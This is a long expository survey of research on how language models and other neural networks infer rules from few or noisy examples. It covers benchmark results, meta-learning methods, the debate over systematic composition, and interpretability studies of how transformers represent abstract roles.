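In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models find a rule when some examples are wrong. The model saw ten input-output pairs, with a warning that some might contain noise, and had to return the rule as a Python function. The researchers ran that function on ten clean test cases and counted the task as solved only if all ten outputs were correct, so a model could not score by guessing individual answers.

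The tasks came from three areas:

- List functions are 250 rules that turn one list of numbers into another, for example by sorting or reversing it. In a noisy example, random numbers replace some of those in the output.
- The ciphers are Caesar, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, Atbash, which reverses the alphabet so that A becomes Z, and Keyboard, which maps the alphabet onto the order of the keys, so that A becomes Q and B becomes W. Noisy examples have wrong letters in the output.
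- The arithmetic tasks are additions in base 7, 8 or 9. Here the noisy examples are correct sums in ordinary base 10, so the errors themselves follow a rule.

The following scores are for models that had to answer directly, without reasoning first. They are averages over three runs.

| Wrong examples among the ten | GPT-4o, list functions | DeepSeek-V3, list functions | GPT-4o, Caesar | DeepSeek-V3, Caesar |
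|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.9% | 43.1% | 68.3% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 36.9% | 40.8% | 75.3% | 24.3% |
| 2 | 31.9% | 35.3% | 75.3% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 26.1% | 30.5% | 64.7% | 11.0% |

On list functions, GPT-4o's score fell by about a third when three of the ten examples were wrong. Part of that drop may come from having fewer correct examples, which the test doesn't separate from the harm done by the wrong ones. The Caesar results are stranger, because one wrong example halved DeepSeek-V3's score but raised GPT-4o's by seven points.

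Accuracy can also stay the same while the set of solved tasks changes. Li and colleagues therefore calculated a consistency score, the share of tasks with the same outcome, solved or unsolved, under clean and noisy examples. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, solved 65 of 100 Atbash tasks with clean examples and 65 with one wrong example in ten. It solved 50 tasks in both conditions and failed 20 in both, for a consistency score of 70%. With noisy examples, it failed 15 tasks it had solved with clean ones and solved 15 it had failed. On list functions, it lost 25 of 250 tasks and gained 6, and accuracy fell from 76.0% to 68.4%.

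A model that samples its answers will solve some tasks on one attempt and fail them on the next, even when the prompt is identical. The 30 switches on Atbash therefore mix the effect of noise with this ordinary variation, and since they split evenly between gains and losses, they are weak evidence that noise helps some tasks. The lopsided result on list functions is better evidence that noise does harm.

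Familiarity mattered more than noise. With one wrong example in ten and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o solved 85% of the Caesar tasks, 20% of the Atbash tasks and 4% of the Keyboard tasks. Atbash is no more complicated than Caesar but much less common. In their reasoning, the models often mistook Atbash and Keyboard for Caesar shifts, and GPT-4o mistook sums in base 7 or 9 for sums in base 8 or for decimal sums with a constant added. DeepSeek-V3 solved between 67% and 83% of the arithmetic tasks in the same condition, so the gap was not universal.

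*MatheMagic* (2025), a benchmark built on altered rules of arithmetic, found that the models it tested treated examples of a consistent altered rule as meaningful, rather than dismissing them as noise. They failed because they inferred the wrong rule. Most models did better when given the rule in words with no examples than when given 512 examples without the rule.

Likelihood calculations support the same conclusion for list functions. In the vowel example, the two odd labels happened to suggest a simple alternative rule. Random numbers in an output list seldom do, so a learner that had the true rule among its candidates could easily see that it fits nine examples out of ten. The models therefore probably had trouble coming up with the rule in the first place.

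The remedy that Li and colleagues propose addresses this difficulty. It is a small case of program search:

1. The model proposes one rule from each of several random subsets of the examples, and one more from the full set.
2. A Python interpreter runs every proposed rule on all the examples, and the rule that gets the most right goes forward.
3. The model sees some of the cases that this rule gets right and wrong, and revises it. A revision replaces the old rule only if it fits more of the examples.
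4. The process stops when the fit is good enough or the attempts run out.

Subsets help because some of them contain no wrong examples. If one of ten examples is wrong, a random subset of five leaves it out half the time, and the chance that at least one of five such subsets is clean is 97%. If three are wrong, a subset of five is clean only 8% of the time, and the chance that at least one of five is clean falls to 35%.

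With one wrong example in ten, GPT-4o scored 57.2% on list functions using the method and 42.4% using a majority vote over several chains of reasoning. Nearly all of the gain came before any revision, when the score was already 54.0%. But the method also scored 58.8% on clean examples, compared with 39.9% for direct answers, so most of the improvement comes from proposing several rules and running them, and has little to do with noise. Since the method picks the rule with the fewest misses, as Angluin and Laird's strategy does, its only protection against an overcomplicated rule is the model's tendency not to propose one.

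GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024 and R1 from January 2025, so these scores are out of date. Two benchmarks from early 2026 tested newer reasoning models with other kinds of noise. *AgentNoiseBench* tested agents that use software tools and found that models with a thinking mode were less robust than models without one in most scenarios. *Lost in the Noise* found that even random documents in the prompt could sharply reduce the accuracy of strong reasoning models. Neither result carries over easily to rule induction, because a model can recognise an irrelevant document by its subject but can't tell a wrong example from a right one until it has a rule to check them against.

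### Why studies of noisy prompts disagree

In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues reported that replacing the labels in a prompt with random ones often hurt language models' performance very little. The tasks were standard ones, such as judging whether a review is positive, and a model that has already learned what a positive review is can take the format from the prompt and ignore the labels. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that models hardly use labels. A model has to use them when they are its only source for the concept.

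Later studies reached apparently opposite conclusions. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten noisy examples among 39 badly damaged a small transformer's predictions. In *From Compression to Expansion* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), wrong examples did little harm until they made up more than 40% of the prompt. Tolerance for noise was also high in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) and *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng, 2026).

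| Study | Learner | Task | Noise in the examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Small transformer trained on exact curves | Predict the next point on a curve | Random amounts added to 10 of 39 values | Error rises more than 500-fold on basic curves |
| Jiang and colleagues | DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a pretrained language model | Familiar letter and list tasks | Wrong answers in up to 40% of the pairs | Little loss, then a rapid fall beyond 40% |
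| Lutz and colleagues | Small transformers trained with noisy labels | Sort points into classes | 30% of labels changed at random | Same averaging procedure as with clean labels |
| Chandrupatla and colleagues | A classifier with a single trained matrix, trained with noisy labels | Sort points into two clusters | 20% to 40% of labels flipped | High accuracy if the clusters are far apart |

Training probably explains much of the contrast. Zhang and colleagues' transformer was trained only on curves whose points were exactly right, which put it in the position of a learner that assumes η = 0. The noise was also severe, with a standard deviation of 1 or 2 on curves whose height was at most 1. With a standard deviation of 1, making ten values noisy raised the error to about half that of random guessing, and making all 39 noisy raised it only a little further. Training the same transformer on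 noisy curves would show how much of this error is avoidable.

Jiang and colleagues' result has more to do with the number of possible answers. One of their tasks is to give the next letter of the alphabet. Suppose that 9 of 15 examples follow this rule and the other 6 have random wrong letters. The examples are about 280 million times more likely under "next letter, with 40% errors" than under "any letter at random", because random letters would almost never match one rule nine times out of 15. With only two possible labels, the same 9 hits and 6 misses favour the rule by 1.35 to 1. The same error rate therefore makes the rule much harder to detect in the same/different task than in a task with many possible answers.

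The model's internal numbers fit this account. Jiang and colleagues recorded the list of numbers that DeepSeek-Coder computes at the end of the prompt, just before it answers. With less than 40% noise, in the layer that separated the tasks best, lists from the same task were more alike than lists from different tasks. Beyond 40%, the lists for different tasks overlapped and accuracy fell quickly. But this was an easier test than learning an unfamiliar rule, because the model only had to tell apart a few tasks it already knew, such as copying a letter or taking the first item of a list.

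Chandrupatla and colleagues' classifier multiplies each example point by its label, +1 or −1, and averages the results to get a vector that points from one cluster towards the other. It tolerates noise because, on average, flipping a fraction η of the labels shrinks the vector to 1 − 2η of its original length but keeps its direction. With 20 examples and 8 flipped labels, the 8 wrong examples cancel 8 of the 12 correct ones, which leaves a fifth of the original length. That is enough when the clusters are far apart. When Chandrupatla and colleagues brought the clusters close together and also flipped 20% of the query labels, accuracy fell to chance.

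Lutz and colleagues found that their transformers use a more elaborate form of averaging, in which points with similar positions and labels move closer together with each layer. Correct labels reinforce each other, and randomly flipped labels mostly cancel out because they are spread across the wrong classes.

Averaging works here because each class occupies its own region of space. It would not work on the raw letters of a structural concept, since averaging AA and BB doesn't help a network recognize CC. Noise could average out only after the network had computed whether the letters match. The tolerance of 30% or 40% noise in these studies is therefore only weak evidence that networks would tolerate as much when learning structural concepts.

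The studies also differ on whether the position of a wrong example matters. Jiang and colleagues found that a wrong example did more damage late in the prompt than early, because the correct examples after an early one gradually undid the damage. Zhang and colleagues found that their ten noisy examples did serious harm wherever they were placed. The difference may again come from training, but neither study tested that.

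### When the input is wrong instead of the label

Under random label noise, the true rule still makes the fewest mistakes in the long run, so more data eventually helps. Under feature noise, a wrong rule can make fewer mistakes than the true one. Suppose the true rule is "yes if all three switches are on", and all eight settings of the switches are equally common. The label is always correct, but a faulty recorder independently reverses each switch's setting with probability 0.3. When the record shows all three switches on, the chance that they really were on is 0.7³, or 34%. The best guess is therefore "no", as it is for every other record. A learner that always says "no" is wrong 12.5% of the time, while the true rule, applied to the same faulty records, is wrong 16.4% of the time. More data would only strengthen the evidence for "always no".

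In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with transformers trained from scratch on strings of bits. They calculated each label from the clean string, flipped some of the bits, trained the network on the altered strings with their original labels, and tested it on clean strings. They measured how simple a function is by its sensitivity, which is the sum, over all the bits, of the probability that flipping that bit changes the output. The three-switch rule has a sensitivity of 0.75, and "always no" has 0.

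Peters and colleagues proved that for random functions of many bits, the best predictor on noisy inputs is on average less sensitive than the true function. They then trained transformers on 3,200 random functions that each depended on five to eight bits. The networks came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but generally failed on clean ones, because they had learned the best predictor for noisy inputs, which was not the true function.

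Some functions are their own best predictors even on noisy inputs, including parity (whether the number of ones is odd) and majority over an odd number of bits. On majority, a typical transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs. The same/different task with two yes-or-no features is also a parity problem, so in principle noise does not change the best rule for at least this structural concept. For example, if each bit flips with probability 0.3, two recorded bits that match still come from a matching pair 58% of the time.

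Transformers are further handicapped by a tendency to learn functions with low sensitivity. To isolate this tendency, Peters and colleagues chose a case in which the true function and a much simpler one were about equally accurate on noisy data. The transformers learned the simpler function. When Peters and colleagues changed the training objective to reward sensitivity, the transformers could learn the true function, but only if the reward had about the right strength. LSTMs failed on the same case because they memorised the training strings. The reward generally did not help transformers when the simpler function was much more accurate on noisy data.

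These experiments used small networks, independent bit flips and fairly high noise rates, so they do not show that a large language model would make the same mistake with ten examples in its prompt, or that corrupted pixels would cause it in a vision-language model. The problem can disappear at a lower noise rate. If the recorder reverses each switch with probability 0.1, a record of three switches on is right 73% of the time, and the true rule is again the best predictor.

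Even at the higher rate, the faulty records still carry information about the rule. The label is "yes" for 34% of records showing three switches on, 15% of those showing two, 6% of those showing one and 3% of those showing none. A learner that includes the recorder's errors in its likelihood could infer "all three on" from these percentages. But it would have to know or estimate how the recorder fails, and it would need far more than a handful of examples to tell 34% from 15%.

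## Learned similarity and learning to learn

Averaging a few noisy examples helps only if the network averages the right features. The first successful neural methods for few-shot learning, developed mainly between 2015 and 2019, therefore focused mainly on learning good features. A network was trained on many familiar classes until its internal representations of examples from the same class were close together. It could then learn a new class with very little further learning, sometimes just by averaging the representations of the new examples.

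### Omniglot and training in episodes

Much of this work used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019), written by the dataset's makers, reviews its first years. In the original one-shot task, the learner sees one drawing of a new character and has to find the same character among 20 drawings from the same alphabet. People made errors on about 4.5% of trials, though they answered quickly and were not rewarded for accuracy.

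Ordinary training fits this task badly. A network that has learned to tell 964 characters apart has 964 outputs, and none of them stands for a new character. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues got round this in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) by making the training look like the test. Each training step is a small few-shot task, called an episode:

1. Pick a few classes at random from the training data.
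2. Pick a few examples of each class as the shots, and other examples of the same classes as the queries.
3. Let the network classify the queries with the help of the shots, and adjust its weights to reduce its errors.

The next episode uses other classes, so the network gains little by memorising any particular set. Learning to use the shots well helps in every episode.

### Prototypical networks

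The simplest method of this kind is the prototypical network, from Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. A neural network *f* turns each example *x* into a list of numbers *f*(*x*), called its embedding. The prototype **c**ₖ of class *k* is the average embedding of that class's shots. The network then compares the query with every prototype:

P(class *k* | *x*) = exp(−*d*(*f*(*x*), **c**ₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−*d*(*f*(*x*), **c**ⱼ))

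Here *d* is the squared distance, and the sum runs over all the classes in the episode. The nearest prototype gets the highest probability.

Suppose that an embedding has just two numbers and that there are two shots of each of two characters.

| Character | Embedded shots | Prototype | Squared distance from a query at (1.5, 2) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 1) and (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 | 88% |
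| Second | (3, 0) and (3, 2) | (3, 1) | 2.25 + 1 = 3.25 | 12% |

Training adjusts *f* to raise the probability of the correct class. At test time the weights stay fixed, and learning a new character means computing one more average.

Snell and colleagues reported 96.0% accuracy at choosing among 20 new Omniglot characters from one example each. Their test was easier than the original Omniglot task because the 20 characters came from different alphabets. The training set was also larger, with 4,800 classes, because a character rotated by 90 degrees counted as a new one. When Lake and colleagues retrained the method for the original task, its error rate was 13.7%, about the same as the 13.5% of an ordinary network from 2015 that had never trained in episodes. The method's error rate rose to about 30% when it had only five alphabets to train on. Bayesian Program Learning, which represents each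 character as a small program for drawing it, stayed at about 4% under the same restriction.

Neural networks could do better than people on the original task, but they needed more data. One network reached an error rate of 1.5% after training on rotated and distorted characters. It learned each new class from one example, but only after training on a great many other classes.

### MAML's two loops

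Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, changes the weights for every new task. Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced it in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), and McCoy and Griffiths later used it to find their network's starting weights for formal languages. The method has two loops:

- The inner loop begins at the starting weights *θ* and takes a few training steps on one task's shots. A single step gives *θ*′ = *θ* − α∇*L*(*θ*), where *L* is the error on the shots, ∇*L* is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and α is the step size.
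- The outer loop measures how well the adapted weights *θ*′ do on the task's queries. It then changes the starting weights *θ* so that the error after adaptation will be lower, on average over many tasks.

Fast adaptation from good starting weights seems to explain less of MAML's success than one might expect. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested networks trained with MAML on miniImageNet, a benchmark of small colour photographs, where the network had to choose among five new classes. When they stopped every layer except the last from adapting at test time, accuracy fell only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. The last layer still has to adapt, because its first output might stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next.

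Leaving the earlier layers out of the inner loop during training as well gave 46.7% and 61.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from good features that the network could reuse unchanged. This makes MAML much more like a prototypical network than it first appears.

The finding may not hold when new tasks look very different from the old ones. According to *Meta-ticket* (2022), BOIL, a variant of MAML that adapts the earlier layers, beat MAML when the test images came from a different dataset.

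Episodic training is still in use, now often with transformers. Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, note that the older methods often did well only within one domain. They trained a transformer on episodes from a collection of 30 image datasets in ten domains, such as plants and vehicles, and tested it on a domain they had left out. It could match, and sometimes beat, a transformer trained on a single large dataset. The method still relied on features from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs.

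### What an average loses

A picture of a circle above a square has the same parts as a picture of a square above a circle. Suppose an embedding has one number for "contains a circle" and one for "contains a square". Every picture of either kind becomes (1, 1), so both prototypes are also (1, 1). The network then gives each class a probability of 50% whatever the query is.

Recording each shape's height would solve this problem, because the sign of the height difference shows which shape is on top. Equality is harder to handle this way. If the embedding has a separate feature for each letter in each position, AA and BB have the same average as AB and BA. Snell and colleagues show that choosing the nearest prototype by squared distance is equivalent to comparing weighted sums of the features, so it fails here for the same reason that scoring each letter separately does.

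As with noisy examples, the network has to compute the relation first. A single feature for "the two letters match" would be enough, if training had produced one. Relations between particular parts need more features. With 100 shapes, a separate feature for every case of "X above Y" would require 9,900 features, and none would cover a shape the network had never seen.

### Matching the parts before averaging them

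Probabilistic Schema Induction (PSI) also builds prototypes, but it averages graphs instead of single lists of numbers. *Few-Shot Learning of Visual Compositional Concepts through Probabilistic Schema Induction* (Lee, Webb and colleagues, 2025) represents each object in a picture as a node, which holds numbers describing the object's appearance. Every pair of objects has two edges, one in each direction, and each edge holds seven numbers for relations such as "inside", "touching", "same shape" and distance. Like Winston's program, PSI represents objects separately from the relations between them.

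1. PSI matches each object in an example with one node of the class's prototype graph, called the schema. The matching of edges follows from this, since two edges correspond only if the objects at both ends do. PSI starts from a nearly arbitrary matching and adjusts it to make the graphs as similar as possible.
2. It averages the matched nodes and edges to get the schema.
3. It learns a weight for each relation, favouring those that are consistent within a class and differ between the classes.
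4. To classify a query, it matches the new graph with both schemas and picks the more similar one.

Suppose one example shows a cat inside a box and another shows a dog inside a house. If PSI matches the cat with the dog and the box with the house, "inside" averages 1 in one direction and 0 in the other. If it matches the cat with the house and the box with the dog, "inside" averages one half in both directions, and the schema no longer records which object is inside which.

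The similarity of two graphs is

*G* = α*G*(nodes) + (1 − α)*G*(edges)

where α, which has nothing to do with MAML's step size, sets how much the objects' appearance counts. The circle and square show why both terms can matter. With α = 1, the two pictures have the same parts and look identical. With α = 0, both pictures show one thing above another, so PSI can match the circle with the square and again find no difference. Only a mixture can separate them.

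Lee and colleagues tested PSI on the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, which has 23 problems whose objects are irregular outlines. The positive and negative pictures in each problem contain similar objects and differ only in how those objects are related. About half the problems depend on a relation between two objects, such as one being inside the other. The researchers measured how far each model's accuracy was from people's on these problems as the number of examples grew.

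| Model | What it works with | Typical gap from human accuracy (root mean square) | Mean absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI with α learned | Objects and relations | 5.3 points | 3.1 points |
| Control: PSI with image patches | Square patches of the picture, no relations | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |
| Control: ordinary prototype | One list of numbers for the whole picture | 8.1 points | 7.7 points |
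| PSI with α fixed | Objects, relations or an equal mixture | 11.4 points or more | 10.8 points or more |

PSI was most accurate when it used relations alone and was at chance when it used objects alone, but a different version was closest to people. The learned α averaged 0.44, which Lee and colleagues take as a hint that people rely partly on the objects' appearance. But α had a standard deviation of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it must often have been close to 0 or 1, and the average is poor evidence for a blend of objects and relations on any single problem.

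The comparison with the controls was also uneven, because PSI got its relations from the software that drew the pictures, with a little random noise added, while both controls had to work from the pictures. The result supports the claim that relations help a learner that already has them, but it doesn't show how a learner would extract them from pixels. In the other half of the problems, the rule concerns a relation between relations, such as two small objects being equally far from a large one. This version of PSI cannot represent such rules, and no model came close to the human results. The best model, which used image patches, was off by 12.3 points.

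### Alien figures

People also generalise in ways that the examples alone do not justify. In *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2024) showed participants one to six "alien figures", each built from up to three simple shapes joined at their sides, and asked which new figures belonged to the same kind. Some kinds required a particular part, some a fixed arrangement, and some an abstract pattern such as "any shape attached to a copy of itself".

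Zhou and colleagues compared the judgements of 77 people with several models. The main model was a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses were short programs for building figures. It used the size principle and a prior that favoured shorter programs.

| Model | Average correlation with people's judgements |
|---|---|
| Full program model | 0.901 |
| Program model without variables such as "any shape X" | 0.835 |
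| Similarity between written descriptions of the figures | 0.813 |
| Program model without "contains this part" | 0.810 |
| Similarity between features from a pretrained image network | 0.577 |

Giving a model a description of the parts closes much of the gap between the top and bottom rows, even if the model only measures similarity. The image network was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on photographs and not on these line drawings. The full model had an advantage because the researchers designed its programs for these figures and fitted its prior to the same human judgements.

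The fitted prior is still informative, because it put the probability that a figure's orientation is irrelevant at 0.999. If a figure looks different in all four orientations, the size principle multiplies the odds in favour of a fixed orientation by four for each example in that orientation, so three examples multiply them by 64. People mostly accepted rotated figures anyway, perhaps because turning a familiar object seldom changes its name.

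### Practising composition

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used the difference between parts and structure to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. Anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", an ability called systematicity. A system that stores a relation and its parts separately has this ability almost automatically, but nothing in an ordinary neural network guarantees it.

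Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, answered that a network could learn to be systematic through practice. They called their method meta-learning for compositionality, or MLC. Its tasks use made-up words that stand for coloured circles or for operations on them:

- "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue.
- "fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
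- "blicket" surrounds one colour with another, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "kiki" swaps what stands on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

"Wif blicket dax kiki lug" is therefore blue, green, red, green. Lake and Baroni trained a transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated words and rules. The network took the examples and the query as one input, and its weights stayed fixed at test time.

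After 14 examples, 25 people gave exactly the right output for 80.7% of the new instructions. The best run of the network was right 82.4% of the time when it sampled its answers and 100% when it gave its most probable answer. Some of the network's resemblance to people came from its training answers, which included typical human mistakes at roughly the human rate.

MLC also did well on SCAN, a benchmark in which models translate commands into actions. When the training data showed "jump" only on its own, an ordinary transformer failed on 99% of the commands that combined it with other words, while MLC failed on 0.22%. But MLC failed on every command that required a longer output than any it was trained on. Lake and Baroni wrote that a new episode has to resemble the training episodes for MLC to succeed.

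Critics object that this condition leaves little of the original claim. Woydt and Wüst (2025) argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that such systems succeed, if at all, only in a very restricted setting. Irie and Lake (2024) had already defended the general approach in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*. They argue that networks used to fail because ordinary training neither rewarded systematic generalisation nor gave them practice at it. Language models get some practice from text that introduces a new word and then reuses it, so in-context learning may be unintended meta-learning. They accept that a network will probably not transfer a practised skill to very different problems.

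That reply covers only failures outside the range of training, but Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) found failures within it in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. They first checked how new the 200 validation grammars were. In 178 of them, the three operations had forms that had already occurred together in training, and only one grammar contained a completely new form. Their own copy of the transformer scored 95.2% on the 200 grammars.

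Willkomm and colleagues then gave the network one rule that swaps two strings and one that keeps them in order, along with examples of both two-step combinations. The network reproduced every example. On three-step chains that alternated the rules, it scored 0% in one arrangement and 2.6% in the other. In the first arrangement, most of its wrong answers matched the result of applying the swapping rule three times. Yet when the researchers posed the inner part and the final step as separate queries, the network got both right at least 98.8% of the time.

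Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the network that Lake and Baroni had released on 100 new queries, keeping the original grammar and examples. The network answered 51 of these correctly under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 under none. One query differed from an original test item by a single word, and the network got it right 46% of the time. Shuffling the order of the examples, as Lake suggested, raised this to 64%, although the order should not have affected the answer.

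The network had practised operations that produce two to eight circles, and it could not learn to repeat a colour once or nine times. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a new network without rules of length four. This network could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although it had practised shorter and longer rules.

Nobody has yet established how people would do on Willkomm and colleagues' hardest queries, so these failures do not show that people are more systematic under the same conditions. Willkomm and colleagues suggest that broad training data may mask a similar weakness in large models, but they tested only small networks. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite GPT-4's score of 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but that result dates from 2023, several model generations ago.

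## How a transformer separates a relation from the things related

Lake and Baroni's network could compose rules within limits, but its scores do not show how it represented a rule or the things the rule applied to. Researchers can study a network's representations directly because they can record every number it computes, change some of them and run it again. The clearest results concern very simple structural concepts, such as the pattern ABA.

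### What an attention head does

Each layer of a transformer adds to the numbers that represent a token instead of replacing them, so later layers can use what earlier ones computed. Information moves between tokens only through attention heads. Llama3-70B, an open language model that Meta released in 2024, has 64 heads in each of its 80 layers.

From each token's list, a head computes three shorter lists: a query **q**, a key **k** and a value **v**. (This "query" has nothing to do with the new case that a learner must judge.) Leaving out a scaling constant, the head's output at position *i* is

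Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ**v**ⱼ, where *w*ᵢⱼ = exp(**q**ᵢ·**k**ⱼ) / Σₘ exp(**q**ᵢ·**k**ₘ)

The sums run over position *i* and all earlier positions. Position *i* "attends to" position *j* when the weight *w*ᵢⱼ is large. Queries and keys determine where information comes from, and values determine what information moves (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*). A head can therefore match two tokens because they are the same word but pass on other information, such as the word's position.

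The best-known type of attention head is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and the word "Aunt" appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Sally" and copies it. This copying doesn't help when the words haven't appeared earlier in the text.

### One prompt, three stages

Suppose a prompt has three lines: "lamp^river^lamp", "cloud^fork^cloud" and the unfinished "stone^music^". The pattern is ABA, so the next word should be "stone". An ordinary induction head has nothing to copy, because "music" has not appeared before.

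Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B 2,000 such prompts, made of random English tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB. It completed 95% of them correctly. They propose that it does so in three stages:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, turn words into roles. The second "lamp" attends to the first, but the value it receives mostly carries a position, "first word of this example", and not the word itself. The third word now has role A. In "river^lamp^lamp", the third word would match the second and get role B.
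2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, continue the pattern of roles. The end of the prompt attends to the third word of each finished example. Both of those words have role A, so the heads predict that role A comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, turn the predicted role back into a word. They attend to the word with role A in the unfinished line and copy it, which gives "stone".

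Programmers call the last step dereferencing: a program uses a variable's name to look up its current value.

### Swapping, watching and removing heads

The main evidence comes from causal mediation analysis. Researchers run a network on two prompts, copy one component's output from the second run into the first, and see how the answer changes. Finding information inside a network does not show that the network uses it, but a swap can. Yang and colleagues built their prompts like this:

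| Prompt | Finished examples | Unfinished example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ABA) | lamp river lamp, cloud fork cloud | stone music | stone |
| Other rule (ABB) | river lamp lamp, fork cloud cloud | music stone | stone |
| Other word order (ABA) | lamp river lamp, cloud fork cloud | music stone | music |

The original prompt and the ABB prompt have the same right answer, and their finished examples end in the same words. If a component carries only the word "lamp" or "stone", swapping its output between these two prompts should change nothing. If it carries a role, the swap puts role B into an ABA prompt, and the model should become more likely to answer "music", which is wrong in both prompts. Swapping outputs between the original prompt and the third prompt tests for words instead, because both follow the ABA rule and only a component that carries a particular word should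 change the answer.

The score for a swap is the change in the lead of "music" over "stone" in the raw scores that the network later converts into probabilities. If "music" was 4 points behind before the swap and 1 point ahead after it, the score is 5. Over 20 prompts, swapping roles had its effect at the third word of each example in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. Swapping words had its effect at the end of the prompt in later layers. A fairly small set of heads produced the effect in each case.

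Attention patterns also matched the proposal. Yang and colleagues averaged these patterns over 1,378 correctly answered prompts for each rule, using the ten highest-scoring heads of each kind. In the symbol abstraction heads, the third word attended to the first under ABA and to the second under ABB. The pattern was sharper in the second example than in the first, which suggests that the heads themselves benefit from context.

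They then compared the heads' outputs across prompts in which the same word had different roles. Symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads produced similar outputs mainly when the roles matched, though their outputs also contained some information about the words. Retrieval heads produced similar outputs when the words matched.

Finally, Yang and colleagues removed heads one after another, starting with the highest-scoring. For each of the three kinds of head, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they removed low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to lower the probability as much. This test also used only 20 prompts. The swapping and attention tests covered only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so those tests do not explain the 5% it got wrong.

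Across all heads, scores for symbolic induction correlated only weakly (0.13) with scores for ordinary induction, but strongly (0.82) with scores for producing "function vectors". These are lists of numbers that summarise the task in a prompt's examples. Adding one to a different prompt can make the model perform that task there.

### Other networks, other solutions

The team later tested 13 models from four families and found similar mechanisms in three of the families, but not in GPT-2, the oldest. A separate study, *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025), found that even a two-layer model could learn an abstract template and complete it.

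Transformers can also solve this task without all three stages. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB, with one finished example per prompt. Symbol abstraction heads appeared again, in the first layer, but the other two stages did not. Instead, the network stored the two words of the unfinished example in separate sets of directions in its list of numbers. Later layers either rotated these directions or left them unchanged, depending on the rule, so that the right word ended up where the output layer would read it.

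Li and Webb measured how much each network relied on roles by editing its activations. They averaged the activations at the third word over many ABA prompts and did the same for ABB. Then, in a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average. They also made the reverse edit in ABB prompts. The "flip rate" is how often an edit switched the network's answer to that of the other pattern. It reached 100% in some networks and was near zero in others, depending on how varied the training data were. Some networks with low flip rates were nearly perfect on ordinary test prompts, so high accuracy on a pattern is poor evidence that a model has learned it in terms of roles.

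Attention seems less important than the three-stage account implies. The flip rate stayed at 100% when Li and Webb forced queries, keys and values to share weights, which should have made it harder for attention to match on one kind of information and pass on another. Even plain networks without attention showed the same signs of roles.

### Roles that are more than positions

In all these prompts, the first word of the example has role A and the second has role B, so a "role" might be only a position in the line. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested this in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* with short texts about families, age comparisons and other relations, using 11 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights.

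One text says that Alice has daughter Beth and Beth has daughter Carol. Another says that Daisy has daughter Eve and Eve has daughter Fiona. The researchers replaced the numbers the model computed at the first "Beth" with those from the first "Eve", then asked the model about Eve's relatives.

- If the transplanted numbers stored a fact about Eve, such as "her mother is Daisy", the model should name Daisy as her mother.
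- If they stored only the name and its place in the text, Eve should become Alice's daughter, but she should have no daughter of her own, because the second sentence still begins with "Beth".
- If they stored the name together with a role in the whole family, Eve should take over both of Beth's relationships.

The models answered as the third account predicts. In their answers, Eve's mother was Alice, her daughter was Carol, and Carol was still Alice's granddaughter. This held in every setting and for every model that could do the task, which generally took more than ten billion weights. The models could still do the task when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

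Names and roles combine by something close to addition. If **a**(*n*, *s*) is the list of numbers for name *n* in role *s*, then

**a**(*n*, *s*) ≈ φ_name(*n*) + φ_role(*s*)

Subtracting the numbers a transformer computes for a name in one role from those for the same name in another role cancels the name and leaves the difference between the roles. Qin and colleagues took this difference from one set of names and applied it to two people in another text. In most settings, the model then answered as if the two people had swapped roles.

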